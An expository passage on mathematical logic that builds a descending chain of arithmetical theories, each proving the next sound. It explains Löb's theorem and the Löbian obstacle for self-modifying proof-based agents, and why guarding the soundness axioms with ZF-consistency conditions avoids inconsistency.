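# Building a descending chain of theories in which each proves the soundness of the next

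## The problem of trusting a theory as strong as one's own

In mathematical logic, a formal theory is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Some theories can prove facts about other theories, including that they are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true. A descending chain of theories is an infinite sequence T_0, T_1, T_2, ... in which each theory proves that the next is sound. Albert Visser constructed such a chain in 1988. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published one in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a paper on how a computer program that acts only on proofs could rely on a successor that does the same. Constructing a chain takes some care because theorems of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb prevent a consistent theory of this kind from proving its own soundness, and the most obvious infinite chain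 is inconsistent for a related reason.

### Arithmetic that can describe proofs

Every theory in the chain extends Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication, plus the usual logical vocabulary. A few axioms fix how these operations behave. The rest are induction axioms, one for each formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many axioms, but whether a given sentence is one of them can be checked mechanically, as explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. Gödel's results depend on this feature, which all the theories in the chain share.

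PA is only about numbers, so statements about proofs must be coded as statements about numbers. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes, *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, assign the number 1 to the symbol "0" and the number 5 to the symbol "=". The string "0=0" then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, and its code is 2^1 × 3^5 × 5^1 = 2430. Factoring 2430 into primes recovers the string. A proof is a finite list of sentences, so it can be coded in the same way as a single, enormous number. "The number n codes a proof of φ from the axioms of T" is then a claim about the arithmetic of n, which a machine can check in finitely many steps.

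Let Pr_T(φ) be the arithmetical sentence expressing that some number codes a proof of φ from the axioms of T. Let Con(T) be the sentence ¬Pr_T(0 = 1), which expresses that T is consistent.

Pr_T(φ) has the form "some number passes this mechanical test". Logicians call such sentences Σ1. Con(T) has the form "every number passes this mechanical test", which makes it Π1. The two forms behave very differently. If a Σ1 sentence is true, some particular number passes the test, and PA can prove as much by working through the computation for that number. So PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. A true Π1 sentence offers no such shortcut. PA can prove that 0 passes, that 1 passes, that 2 passes and so on through all the ordinary numbers, and still have no proof that every number passes. (A false Π1 sentence has a counterexample, so PA refutes it.)

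The argument that PA proves every true Σ1 sentence is elementary enough to formalize in PA. So for each Σ1 sentence σ, PA proves "if σ, then PA proves σ". PA also proves "if σ, then T proves σ" for any theory T that extends PA. In the central case, σ is Pr_T(φ), so PA proves "if T proves φ, then T proves that T proves φ". Schwarz says that proving this case takes "a dozen pages of tedious tinkering" and refers readers to a textbook.

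### Consistency without soundness

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, since no contradiction is true, but a consistent theory can prove plenty of falsehoods. The standard example relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which for theories extending PA comes to this:

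If T is consistent, extends PA and has a mechanically checkable list of axioms, then T does not prove Con(T).

PA is consistent, so by the second incompleteness theorem it does not prove Con(PA). It follows that PA + ¬Con(PA) is also consistent, because if PA and ¬Con(PA) together led to a contradiction, PA alone would prove Con(PA). But the added axiom is a false Σ1 sentence, which states that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Any such proof would also be a proof in the larger theory, so the larger theory proves its own inconsistency even though it is consistent.

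Models make this less paradoxical. Every consistent first-order theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. In any model of PA + ¬Con(PA), some element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". For each ordinary number, PA proves that it codes no such proof, so this element must be larger than every ordinary number. Such elements are called nonstandard numbers, and the axioms of PA cannot exclude them. The LessWrong entry *standard provability predicate* explains that Pr_PA(φ) can hold in such a model even though no ordinary number codes a proof of φ, so PA does not always prove the soundness statement "if PA proves φ, then φ".

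### Soundness as a schema

The natural way to express the soundness of T would be the single sentence "every theorem of T is true". Writing this in the language of arithmetic requires a formula True(x) that holds of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences. Alfred Tarski showed that no such formula exists. His proof can be given with the diagonal lemma, a general method for building a sentence that is provably equivalent to a chosen statement about its own code. If True(x) existed, the lemma would give a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true", which reproduces the liar paradox in arithmetic.

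What arithmetic can express is each case separately. The reflection principle for T, written RFN(T), is the schema

for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)

with one axiom for each formula φ. Inside "T proves φ(x)", the numeral for x stands in place of the variable. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, distinguish this uniform schema from a local one that covers only complete sentences, with no variable x to generalise over. The uniform schema is properly stronger.

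Taking φ to be 0 = 1 gives the instance "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is refutable, this instance is equivalent to Con(T). The full reflection principle is much stronger than consistency. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but it proves the false sentence ¬Con(PA), so the instance of its reflection principle for that sentence is false.

*Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017) credits the logicians Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy with the view that the intended soundness claim is the single sentence, in a language enlarged by a truth predicate. If the truth predicate satisfies minimal conditions, that sentence implies every instance of RFN(T). The schema is therefore what remains of the soundness claim without the truth predicate, and it serves as the working definition of soundness for a chain of arithmetical theories. "T_n proves the soundness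 of T_{n+1}" means that T_n proves every instance of RFN(T_{n+1}).

### Löb's theorem

A consistent theory T that extends PA cannot prove all of RFN(T), because one of the instances is Con(T). One might still hope for most of the others. Löb's theorem, from 1955, destroys that hope:

If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

So the only sentences for which T proves that provability implies truth are those that T proves anyway, and for them the implication is trivial. The proof is short. It uses three facts about any such T, with □A abbreviating Pr_T(A):

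- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
- T proves □A → □□A.

The last of these is the fact about Σ1 sentences that takes a dozen pages to prove. Suppose that T proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (□S → A). Informally, S means "if S is provable, then A". The argument in Schwarz's *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* is then as follows.

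1. T proves S → (□S → A), which is half of the equivalence. By the first fact T also proves that this implication is provable, and two uses of the second fact turn that into □S → (□□S → □A).
2. T proves □S → □□S, so T proves □S → □A.
3. By assumption T proves □A → A, so T proves □S → A.
4. But □S → A is the right-hand side of the equivalence for S. So T proves S.
5. By the first fact T proves □S, and with step 3 this gives A.

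Schwarz compares the proof with a well-known bad argument for the existence of Santa Claus, which starts from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we assume the sentence is true, it follows that Santa Claus exists. This proves the conditional, which is the sentence itself, so Santa Claus exists. The reasoning is a paradox, but it becomes a theorem when "true" is replaced with "provable". Gödel's second theorem follows by taking 0 = 1 for A. Con(T) is the same as "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so if T proves Con(T), it also proves 0 = 1.

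For each particular number n, T proves "if n codes a T-proof of A, then A". If n codes such a proof, T proves A, and if it does not, T proves by computation that it does not. This covers every proof that someone could actually write down. But T cannot prove the statement for all n at once unless A is already a theorem.

Łełyk and Nicolai use these single-proof statements to argue that whoever accepts T is implicitly committed to RFN(T). They assume that provably equivalent theories carry the same commitments, and that if a very weak theory proves that all the numerical instances of a formula are axioms of T, then accepting T commits one to the generalisation. For any formula φ, T already proves each statement "if y codes a T-proof of φ(x), then φ(x)" for particular numbers x and y, so adding all of these to T as axioms leaves its commitments unchanged. By the second assumption, those commitments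 include the generalisation over all x and y, which is an instance of RFN(T). One can reject the second assumption, but it is fairly modest. A person who accepts T thus has good reason to accept a principle that T cannot prove, but this doesn't help a program that can act only on proofs in T.

### An agent that builds its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider such a program. Their agent has a goal G and takes an action only after proving, in some theory T, that the action achieves G. One possible action is to build a successor that acts only on proofs in a theory T'. This case is of interest because AI systems might improve themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) described the task as making an initial agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable.

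To justify building the successor, the parent must prove in T that the successor's actions will achieve G.

1. For every action b, if the successor takes b, then T' proves that b achieves G.
2. For every action b, if T' proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G.
3. Therefore every action that the successor takes achieves G.

Line 1 is a fact about the successor's source code, so the parent can prove it in T by inspecting the program and finding the part that blocks any action without a valid proof. Line 3 follows logically from the other two. (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also allow the successor to do nothing, in which case the parent must separately prove that doing nothing is harmless.) The argument therefore depends on line 2, which is an instance of RFN(T') where actions are coded as numbers and φ(b) is "b achieves G".

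The generality over b is essential because the parent has to accept the successor's proofs without seeing them. If the parent already had the successor's proof about a particular action, and T included the axioms of T', the parent could repeat that proof in T without appealing to reflection. But no such proof exists yet when the parent builds the successor. Nor should the parent have to work out in advance which actions the successor will choose, since a successor whose every move it can predict would be little improvement.

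The most natural choice of T' is T itself, since an agent that merely rewrites its search routine to run faster has no reason to change its theory. But if T' = T and T proves line 2, then T also proves that "every action achieves G" is true if it is provable in T, because a proof of that sentence yields a proof for each action. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action achieves G. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

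*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a variant that shows how bad the conclusion is. The agent has a default action, such as "do nothing", and departs from it only if it can prove that some alternative has at least as much expected utility. If T proved the reflection principle the agent needs for a successor that also uses T, then T would prove that every alternative is at least as good as the successor's default. The default policy would then be the worst of all possible policies, and the agent could approve anything. If T and T' are both ordinary set theory, the reflection principle is unavailable, and the agent cannot use this argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

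### A stack of theories, used from the top down

Löb's theorem does not rule out a parent that uses a stronger theory than its successor. The simplest way to get such theories is to add the reflection principle to PA repeatedly. PA+0 is PA, and PA+(k+1) is PA together with RFN(PA+k). This is the finite part of an iteration that Łełyk and Nicolai define for arbitrary theories.

Each theory in the stack contains the one below it. If φ is an axiom of PA+k, then PA proves that PA+k proves φ, so PA+(k+1) proves φ by its reflection principle. The theories are also all sound, by induction. PA is sound, and if PA+k is sound, then every instance of RFN(PA+k) is true, so PA+(k+1) is sound. No theory in the stack proves its own soundness, so the construction doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem.

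An agent that uses PA+7 can therefore complete the inference for a successor that uses PA+6, which can do the same for one that uses PA+5. After seven rewrites the successor uses PA, and the process stops because PA does not prove the reflection principle for any theory built by adding axioms to PA. If it did, PA would also prove that theory's consistency, and therefore Con(PA). Fallenstein and Soares describe the same stack built on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, instead of PA. They also count seven rewrites, and remark that the solution "does not seem particularly satisfactory".

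Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the end of the chain. An agent that begins with PA+1,000,000 can rewrite itself a million times, because each rewrite uses up one level. Extending the levels into the infinite ordinals does not help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Each successor also works in a strictly weaker theory than its parent, since PA+(k+1) proves Con(PA+k) and PA+k does not, even though the agents are supposed to be improving.

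The stack runs out because it is defined from the bottom up. PA+3 is defined in terms of PA+2, and PA+2 in terms of PA+1, so there has to be a lowest theory whose axioms mention no other. Suppose instead that the numbering starts at the top, with T_0 for the first agent, T_1 for its successor, and so on without end. Every T_n would have to extend PA, so that every generation kept a fixed minimum of mathematical strength, and every T_n would have to prove RFN(T_{n+1}). Can such a chain go on forever with all of its theories consistent?

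## Why the chain without a guard is inconsistent

The obvious way to build such a chain is to require

T_n = PA + RFN(T_{n+1}) for every n.

Every theory would then extend PA, and it would prove the soundness of the next because it has the reflection principle for the next as an axiom schema. But these equations have no first case, so finding out what T_0 is seems to require T_1, which requires T_2, and so on forever. Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, contrasts ascending hierarchies, which grow by continued reflection, with descending ones, which "rest on presumption" and whose theories are "thoroughly ungrounded". So it is not clear at first that the equations define anything.

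### One formula for all the theories

The theories in the chain are well defined even though each refers to the next, because a reflection axiom refers to a theory only through a formula for its axioms. An axiom of T_0 has the form "for every x, if T_1 proves φ(x), then φ(x)". When "T_1 proves φ(x)" is written out in arithmetic, the only part specific to T_1 is the formula for "is an axiom of T_1". We can write down the axiom of T_0 if we have the text of that formula, even if we don't know which sentences satisfy it.

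So it is enough to find one formula τ(n, x), meaning "x codes an axiom of T_n", such that PA proves the following for all n and x:

τ(n, x) if and only if x codes an axiom of PA, or x codes an instance of the reflection principle for the theory with axiom formula τ(n+1, y).

The condition on the right mentions τ, but only as a piece of text, so the diagonal lemma applies. The lemma has a version for formulas with free variables, which Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, apply to sequences of theories. Let δ(n, x, v) be the formula

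x codes an axiom of PA, or x codes an instance of the reflection principle for the theory whose axiom formula is formula number v, with the numeral for n+1 in place of its first variable.

This formula does not contain τ. Let s(v) be the code of the formula that results when the numeral for v replaces the variable v in the formula with code v. Let m be the code of δ(n, x, s(v)), and let τ(n, x) be δ(n, x, s(m)). Then τ is the result of replacing v with the numeral for m in the formula with code m, so s(m) is the code of τ. PA proves this by calculation, so τ satisfies the required equivalence.

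Every T_n is therefore an ordinary theory whose axioms a machine can recognize. The machine compares a sentence with the axioms of PA and with a template for reflection axioms, in which only the numeral for n+1 changes with n. Visser built his chain with the recursion theorem from computability theory, which lets a program use its own source text. Łełyk and Walsh instead use self-reference in arithmetic.

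### Removing the first theory

If we delete T_0 and renumber, the remaining sequence T_1, T_2, T_3, ... satisfies the same equations. This suggests a quick proof that the chain is inconsistent. T_0 proves Con(T_1), which is an instance of RFN(T_1). If PA proved that T_0 and T_1 have the same theorems, then T_0 would also prove Con(T_0), so it would be inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

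Simply raising every index by one does not always turn a proof in T_0 into a proof in T_1, so it cannot justify the missing premise. For example, let a be the code of a reflection axiom of T_1, which mentions T_2. T_0 can prove "a codes an axiom of T_1" by calculation. Raising the index gives "a codes an axiom of T_2", which is false because the reflection axioms of T_2 mention T_3. Replacing a with the code of the corresponding axiom of T_2 does not solve the problem, because a proof can use any arithmetical property of a, such as its being even, and the new code may not have that property.

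Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, avoid the problem by renumbering whole sequences instead of individual proofs. They work over a weaker arithmetic, but the argument is the same for PA. Let D be the sentence "some program lists a sequence of theories S_0, S_1, S_2, ... with these properties":

- (a) S_0 is consistent.
- (b) Every S_n extends PA and proves Con(S_{n+1}).
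- (c) PA proves that the sequence has property (b).

The unguarded chain has properties (b) and (c) by construction, so if T_0 were consistent, D would be true. We now reason in PA + D and take a sequence as described.

1. Delete S_0 and renumber. Some program lists the shorter sequence too.
2. S_0 proves that the shorter sequence has property (a), because S_0 proves Con(S_1).
3. S_0 proves that the shorter sequence has property (b), because PA proves this and S_0 extends PA.
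4. S_0 proves that the shorter sequence has property (c), because whenever PA proves something, PA also proves that PA proves it.
5. So S_0 proves D. Since S_0 is consistent and extends PA, PA + D is consistent.

PA + D thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. If D were true, all the axioms of PA + D would be true, so the theory would be consistent. Therefore D is false, and T_0 is inconsistent. The same argument applies to the sequence that starts at T_n, so every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

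Renumbering the sequence does not affect the argument because D does not refer to a particular sequence. S_0 therefore proves the same sentence D about the shorter sequence that we assumed because of the longer one.

### Two solutions are always equivalent

The collapse is a special case of a theorem about circular definitions of theories. Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein proved it at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, and Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, wrote it up. It concerns families of theories T_i that satisfy equations of the form

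T_i = PA + A_i(0) + A_i(1) + A_i(2) + ...

where the extra axioms can mention provability in any theory of the family, including T_i itself. A mechanical rule must produce A_i(k) from i and k. To write down the axioms before any theories have been fixed, Stiennon adds a placeholder P(j, x) to the language, which stands for "T_j proves the sentence with code x". In the unguarded chain, the extra axioms of T_n are the sentences "for every x, if P(n+1, the code of φ(x)), then φ(x)". (Stiennon's example leaves out the variable x and so uses the weaker local reflection principle, but the proof covers both.)

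A solution is a family of theories U_i, listed by some program, for which PA proves all the equations when P(j, x) means "U_j proves the sentence with code x". The equality sign requires only that the two sides have the same theorems, so they may have different axioms. The theorem is then:

If U and V are both solutions, PA proves that U_i and V_i have the same theorems for every i.

We prove this with Löb's theorem. Ordinary induction would work if each equation referred only to theories earlier in some well-founded order, but in the unguarded chain every equation refers to a later theory, and there is no last one to start from. Let E be the sentence "for every i, U_i and V_i have the same theorems". By Löb's theorem, it is enough to show that PA proves "if PA proves E, then E". So we reason in PA and assume that PA proves E.

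1. Every U_j extends PA, so every U_j proves E.
2. Each extra axiom A_j(k) has a U-version, in which P stands for provability in the theories U_i, and a V-version, in which P stands for provability in the theories V_i. Since U_j proves E, it proves that the two versions are equivalent.
3. U_j proves the U-version, because U is a solution. So U_j also proves the V-version.
4. Since V is a solution, V_j has the same theorems as PA together with the V-versions. So U_j proves every theorem of V_j.
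5. The same argument with U and V exchanged shows that V_j proves every theorem of U_j. So E holds.

Stiennon calls the inference about the two versions the "shadiest step" and supplies a lemma for it. Suppose that a theory T proves ψ1(x, y) ↔ ψ2(x, y) for all x and y. Then, for any formula containing P, T proves that replacing P with ψ1 throughout gives a formula equivalent to the one obtained by replacing P with ψ2. The proof is by induction on how the formula is built up. If the formula is just P(s, t), the results are ψ1(s, t) and ψ2(s, t), which are equivalent by assumption. Logical connectives and quantifiers preserve the equivalence. The main argument takes place inside PA, so PA must also be able to prove the lemma. It can, because the induction is about finite strings of symbols.

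The lemma also explains why the theorem succeeds where rewriting the indices in a proof fails. Replacing P changes which theory an axiom refers to, but every coded sentence keeps its code.

The proof also needs every theory in the family to extend PA, because otherwise U_j might not prove E when PA does. Joosten (*Münchhausen provability*, 2019) runs into this limitation when he defines a hierarchy of provability predicates by a similar recursion. His proof that the recursion has only one solution fails if the theory in which he argues is not provably equivalent to the theory whose provability he describes. He can show by induction that two solutions agree at the lower levels, but the described theory must also prove this, and it may not.

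Stiennon remarks that the theorem might already be in the literature, which does contain a very similar construction for theories arranged in a linear order. *Axiomatizing provable n-provability* (Kolmakov and Beklemishev, 2018) defines iterated reflection along such an order with a fixed-point formula much like τ, and notes that the resulting theories are unique up to provable equivalence. It relies on reflexive induction, a rule essentially due to Ulf Schmerl. Ordinary induction along an order proves φ(α) on the assumption that φ(β) holds for every β below α, whereas reflexive induction assumes that the theory *proves* φ(β) for every β below α.

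Joosten points out that this rule is an application of Löb's theorem and works for any relation in place of "below". One such relation is the one between n+1 and n. So if PA proves "for every n, if PA proves φ(n+1), then φ(n)", then PA proves φ(n) for every n, without any starting case.

The same thing happens with sequences of sentences. *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness* (Leach-Krouse, 2011) uses the diagonal lemma to construct an infinite sequence in which each sentence is equivalent to the claim that all the later ones are provable. All the sentences in the sequence are provable, by a version of Löb's theorem with a free variable.

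### The only solution is an inconsistent one

The renumbered chain T_1, T_2, T_3, ... solves the same equations as the original chain, so the uniqueness theorem implies that PA proves T_0 and T_1 have the same theorems. The quick proof lacked this premise. The number a from the earlier example codes an axiom of T_1 but not of T_2, though it codes a theorem of both.

Stiennon derives the inconsistency without renumbering anything. For every n, let U_n be the theory whose only axiom is a logical contradiction, such as "0 = 1 and not 0 = 1", so that U_n proves every sentence. Then PA + RFN(U_{n+1}) contains the axiom "if U_{n+1} proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". PA proves that U_{n+1} proves 0 = 1, so PA + RFN(U_{n+1}) proves 0 = 1, which PA refutes. U_n and PA + RFN(U_{n+1}) therefore both prove every sentence, so the sequence of U_n is a solution. By the uniqueness theorem, every other solution is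 equivalent to it, so every T_n is inconsistent.

He gives a second solution, which he considers perhaps more illuminating. The diagonal lemma yields a single theory U such that U = PA + RFN(U). U proves its own soundness, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. The constant sequence U, U, U, ... also solves the equations, so each T_n has exactly the same theorems as U. The chain was meant to let an agent rely on its successor without using a theory that proves its own soundness, but without a further change to the definition, the chain is such a theory repeated infinitely many times.

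Gödel's second theorem is itself a consequence of uniqueness. Suppose that U extends PA, has a mechanically checkable list of axioms, and proves Con(U). Consider the single equation

T = PA + the axioms of U + Con(T).

U is a solution, because adding Con(U) to U yields no new theorems. The inconsistent theory is also a solution, because PA proves that this theory is inconsistent. So U has the same theorems as the inconsistent theory, as Gödel's theorem requires.

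Löb's theorem follows in a similar way. Suppose that U proves "if U proves A, then A", and consider

T = PA + the axioms of U + "if T proves A, then A".

U is a solution because it proves the last axiom. U + A is another solution, because PA proves that U + A proves A, and the last axiom then yields A. By uniqueness, U and U + A have the same theorems, so U proves A. The uniqueness theorem itself depends on Löb's theorem, so these proofs are not independent, but they show that the two results are closely related. Stiennon suggests that the uniqueness theorem can be seen as another formulation of Löb's theorem.

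### The general statement that PA must not prove

For the unguarded chain, the uniqueness argument is short. Let A be the sentence "every T_n is inconsistent", and suppose, reasoning in PA, that PA proves A. Every T_n extends PA, so every T_n proves that T_{n+1} is inconsistent. But T_n also proves Con(T_{n+1}), so T_n is inconsistent. This holds for every n, so PA proves that if PA proves A, then A. By Löb's theorem PA proves A, and since PA is sound, A is true.

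This argument needs only that PA proves "for every n, T_n extends PA and proves Con(T_{n+1})", not the full reflection principle or even the equations. The chain is therefore still inconsistent if its axioms are weakened from soundness to consistency. Fallenstein also notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that, in a chain built from consistency statements, T_0 would be inconsistent if PA could prove that every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent.

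But consistent chains do exist. Łełyk and Walsh report that Haim Gaifman asked whether a computable sequence of consistent theories could have each theory prove the consistency of the next. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that it could, even if every theory is a sound extension of PA. They also showed that PA cannot prove, for all n at once, that the nth theory in such a sequence proves the consistency of the next.

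For any particular n, "T_n proves Con(T_{n+1})" is a Σ1 sentence, so if it is true, PA proves it. A repair cannot prevent these separate proofs, so it must block the step from them to a single proof for all n. In the unguarded chain that step is trivial, because all the theories get their axioms from the same template and PA can prove this with n as a variable. The axioms of T_n must therefore depend on n through some condition that PA can verify for each particular number but cannot prove for all numbers.

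## The guard on each soundness clause

Set theory supplies such a condition. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard foundation for mathematics and is far stronger than PA. It proves everything that PA proves about numbers, and it also proves that PA is consistent. Let ψ(n) be the arithmetical formula

n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF.

In the guarded chain,

T_n = PA + all sentences "if ψ(n), then for every x, if T_{n+1} proves φ(x), then φ(x)"

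with one such sentence for each formula φ. The condition ψ(n) is the guard, and the sentences that begin with it make up the soundness clause of T_n. They are the reflection axioms of the unguarded chain with a condition in front.

This definition is circular in the same way as the unguarded one, and the diagonal lemma again yields a single formula for "x codes an axiom of T_n". The only change is that each extra axiom is now a conditional that begins with ψ applied to the numeral for n. A machine can recognize the axioms without checking whether ψ(n) is true, because the conditional is an axiom of T_n either way.

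### Removing the condition

The axioms of T_n assert the soundness of T_{n+1} only on a condition. If ZF is consistent, T_n can remove the condition.

1. No number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, so ψ(n) is true for every n.
2. For each particular n, a machine can check ψ(n) in finitely many steps, and PA can reproduce the calculation. So PA proves ψ(n).
3. T_n extends PA, so T_n proves ψ(n) too. Together with the soundness clause, this gives "for every x, if T_{n+1} proves φ(x), then φ(x)" for every formula φ. So T_n proves RFN(T_{n+1}).

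In the prime-factor coding described earlier, the code of every string is even, so the number 7 codes nothing. PA proves this by a short calculation, and T_7 therefore proves the soundness of T_8. If n codes a long proof in ZF, the calculation has to go through the proof line by line. An agent of generation n would do this calculation once, for its own number, and could then rely on any proof its successor might find.

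Each theory needs its own small piece of the claim that ZF is consistent. If every clause instead began with "if ZF is consistent", PA + ¬Con(ZF) would prove all the clauses, because it refutes their condition. But PA + ¬Con(ZF) doesn't prove Con(PA). If it did, PA alone would prove Con(PA), since PA can also derive Con(PA) from Con(ZF). So no theory in that chain would prove Con(PA), let alone the soundness of the next theory.

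### Why PA cannot prove that the chain goes on forever

PA proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, but it does not prove "for every n, ψ(n)", which is Con(ZF). If PA proved Con(ZF), ZF would prove it too, and ZF would be inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The consistency of ZF rules out any other way for PA to prove that every theory in the chain proves the consistency of the next. Such a proof would be enough for the collapse. Suppose PA proves "for every n, T_n proves Con(T_{n+1})". Now reason in PA, and assume that some number k codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF.

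1. PA refutes ψ(k) by calculation. Every sentence in the soundness clause of T_k has ψ(k) as its condition, so PA already proves all of them, and T_k has the same theorems as PA.
2. By supposition T_k proves Con(T_{k+1}), so PA proves Con(T_{k+1}).
3. T_{k+1} extends PA, so PA proves Con(PA). By Gödel's theorem, PA is inconsistent.

PA would therefore prove "if PA is consistent, then ZF is consistent". ZF would also prove this, and since ZF proves that PA is consistent, ZF would prove its own consistency. So PA does not prove that every theory in the chain proves the consistency of the next. The same argument works for a proof in ZF, so ZF cannot prove this either.

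PA can still verify any number of links that we specify in advance. For example, it can prove that each of the first million theories proves the soundness of the next. But it can't prove that there is no last link. Both arguments showing that the unguarded chain collapses, one by deleting the first theory and the other by applying Löb's theorem directly, needed that general statement.

All the guards are true, and once T_n has removed its guard, it has exactly the theorems of PA + RFN(T_{n+1}). The guarded chain therefore satisfies all the equations that defined the unguarded chain, as does the sequence of inconsistent theories. This is compatible with the uniqueness theorem that Stiennon wrote up, because the theorem applies only to families of theories for which PA proves all the equations at once, with n as a variable, whereas PA proves the guarded chain's equations one at a time.

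PA does prove that the chain satisfies all the guarded equations, because of how we constructed it. The uniqueness theorem therefore applies, so any two constructions that provably satisfy the guarded equations yield theories with the same theorems.

### A guard that fails at 3

To see what would happen if the condition eventually failed, let ψ(n) be the simpler guard "n < 3". We can then work out the chain from the bottom.

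- T_3 has the guard "3 < 3", which PA refutes. The soundness clause adds nothing, so T_3 is PA. The same is true of T_4, T_5 and all later theories.
- T_2 has the guard "2 < 3", which PA proves. So T_2 is PA + RFN(T_3), which is PA+1.
- T_1 is PA + RFN(T_2), which is PA+2.
- T_0 is PA + RFN(T_1), which is PA+3.

Each step uses the fact that PA *proves* the result of the previous one. Two formulas can describe the axioms of the same theory even when PA cannot prove that they do, and their reflection principles might then differ in strength. Here PA can prove all the equalities by short calculations.

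The toy chain is the finite stack from earlier, numbered from the top. All its theories are sound, but it has only three links. T_3 does not prove the soundness of T_4, because both are PA. If the guard were "n < N" for some other number N, T_0 would be PA+N and the chain would have N links.

The ZF guard never fails, but PA cannot prove this. PA + ¬Con(ZF) is consistent, so it has models, and in each of them the guard first fails at some nonstandard number N. In such a model, the guarded chain looks like the toy chain with N in place of 3, and T_0 looks like PA+N. The consistency proof for the guarded chain relies on this resemblance.

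### Guards that are unprovable but still fail

One might expect any guard to work if PA can prove it for each number but not for all of them at once. The obvious candidate is

n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA.

PA proves every instance of this, and by Gödel's theorem it doesn't prove the generalization, which is Con(PA). But the resulting chain is inconsistent.

The trouble is that every theory in the chain proves all the guards at once. T_0, for example, proves Con(T_1), and T_1 extends PA, so T_0 proves Con(PA) and therefore all the guards. PA does not prove them all, but it does not need them. The argument for this is carried out in PA and starts with an arbitrary number n.

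- If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA, then PA proves as much by calculation. T_n can remove its guard, so it proves Con(T_{n+1}).
- If n does code such a proof, then PA is inconsistent. T_n extends PA, so T_n proves every sentence, including Con(T_{n+1}).

In both cases T_n proves Con(T_{n+1}). So PA proves "for every n, T_n extends PA and proves Con(T_{n+1})". The argument from Löb's theorem requires only this, so every T_n is inconsistent. The uniqueness theorem gives the same result, because the same two cases show that the sequence of inconsistent theories solves the equations with this guard.

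The ZF guard behaves differently in the second case, because a contradiction in ZF would not give us one in PA. If k coded a contradiction in ZF, T_k would be PA, and PA does not prove Con(T_{k+1}) unless PA is inconsistent.

A slightly stronger theory in the guard is not enough either. Suppose the guard is "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA+5". Let B be the sentence "for some n, T_n is consistent and the guards of T_n, T_{n+1}, ..., T_{n+5} all hold". We reason in PA + B.

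1. T_{n+5} extends PA. T_{n+4} can remove its guard and proves RFN(T_{n+5}), so it contains PA+1. For the same reason T_{n+3} contains PA+2, and so on up to T_n, which contains PA+5.
2. T_n is consistent, so PA+5 is consistent. Therefore all the guards in the chain hold.
3. So T_n proves Con(T_{n+1}). It also proves the guards of T_{n+1}, ..., T_{n+6} by calculation. So T_n proves B, with n+1 in place of n.
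4. T_n is consistent and extends PA, so PA + B is consistent.

PA + B proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and B is false. But the guards of T_0, ..., T_5 hold because PA+5 is consistent, so the false part of B must be the claim that T_0 is consistent. This is the old argument of deleting the first theory, and it works for PA+k with any fixed k. The theories in the chain are strong enough to prove the consistency of each PA+k, so a guard that depends on some PA+k does not obstruct them.

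ZF is out of reach in the relevant sense, but it is much stronger than necessary. The consistency proof needs a guard theory that proves a single sentence stating that PA+k is consistent for every k. Łełyk and Walsh use a theory weaker than ZF in this way when they build chains for stronger forms of consistency. Their guard depends on an arithmetical theory plus one sentence asserting every finite iteration of the relevant consistency statement.

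Fallenstein remarks that one can also do without an outside theory and use the guard

n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T_0.

The chain's first theory then appears in every guard, including its own, but the diagonal lemma can handle this. Fallenstein makes the remark about a chain in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent, but the reasoning carries over to soundness clauses. Suppose that T_0 were inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in it. Then T_n would be PA, T_{n-1} would be PA+1, and T_0 would be PA+n. But PA+n is sound and therefore consistent, so T_0 is consistent and none of the guards fails. The guard based on PA did not work because T_0 proves Con(PA). T_0 cannot prove that all the guards in this version hold, because together they amount to Con(T_0).

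### Visser's version of the guard

Visser's chain from 1988 has a guard too, in a slightly different form. Łełyk and Walsh reproduce it over a weaker arithmetic. With PA, the theory that Visser used, the definition is:

V_n = PA + RFN(V_{n+1}) if no k ≤ n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and V_n = PA otherwise.

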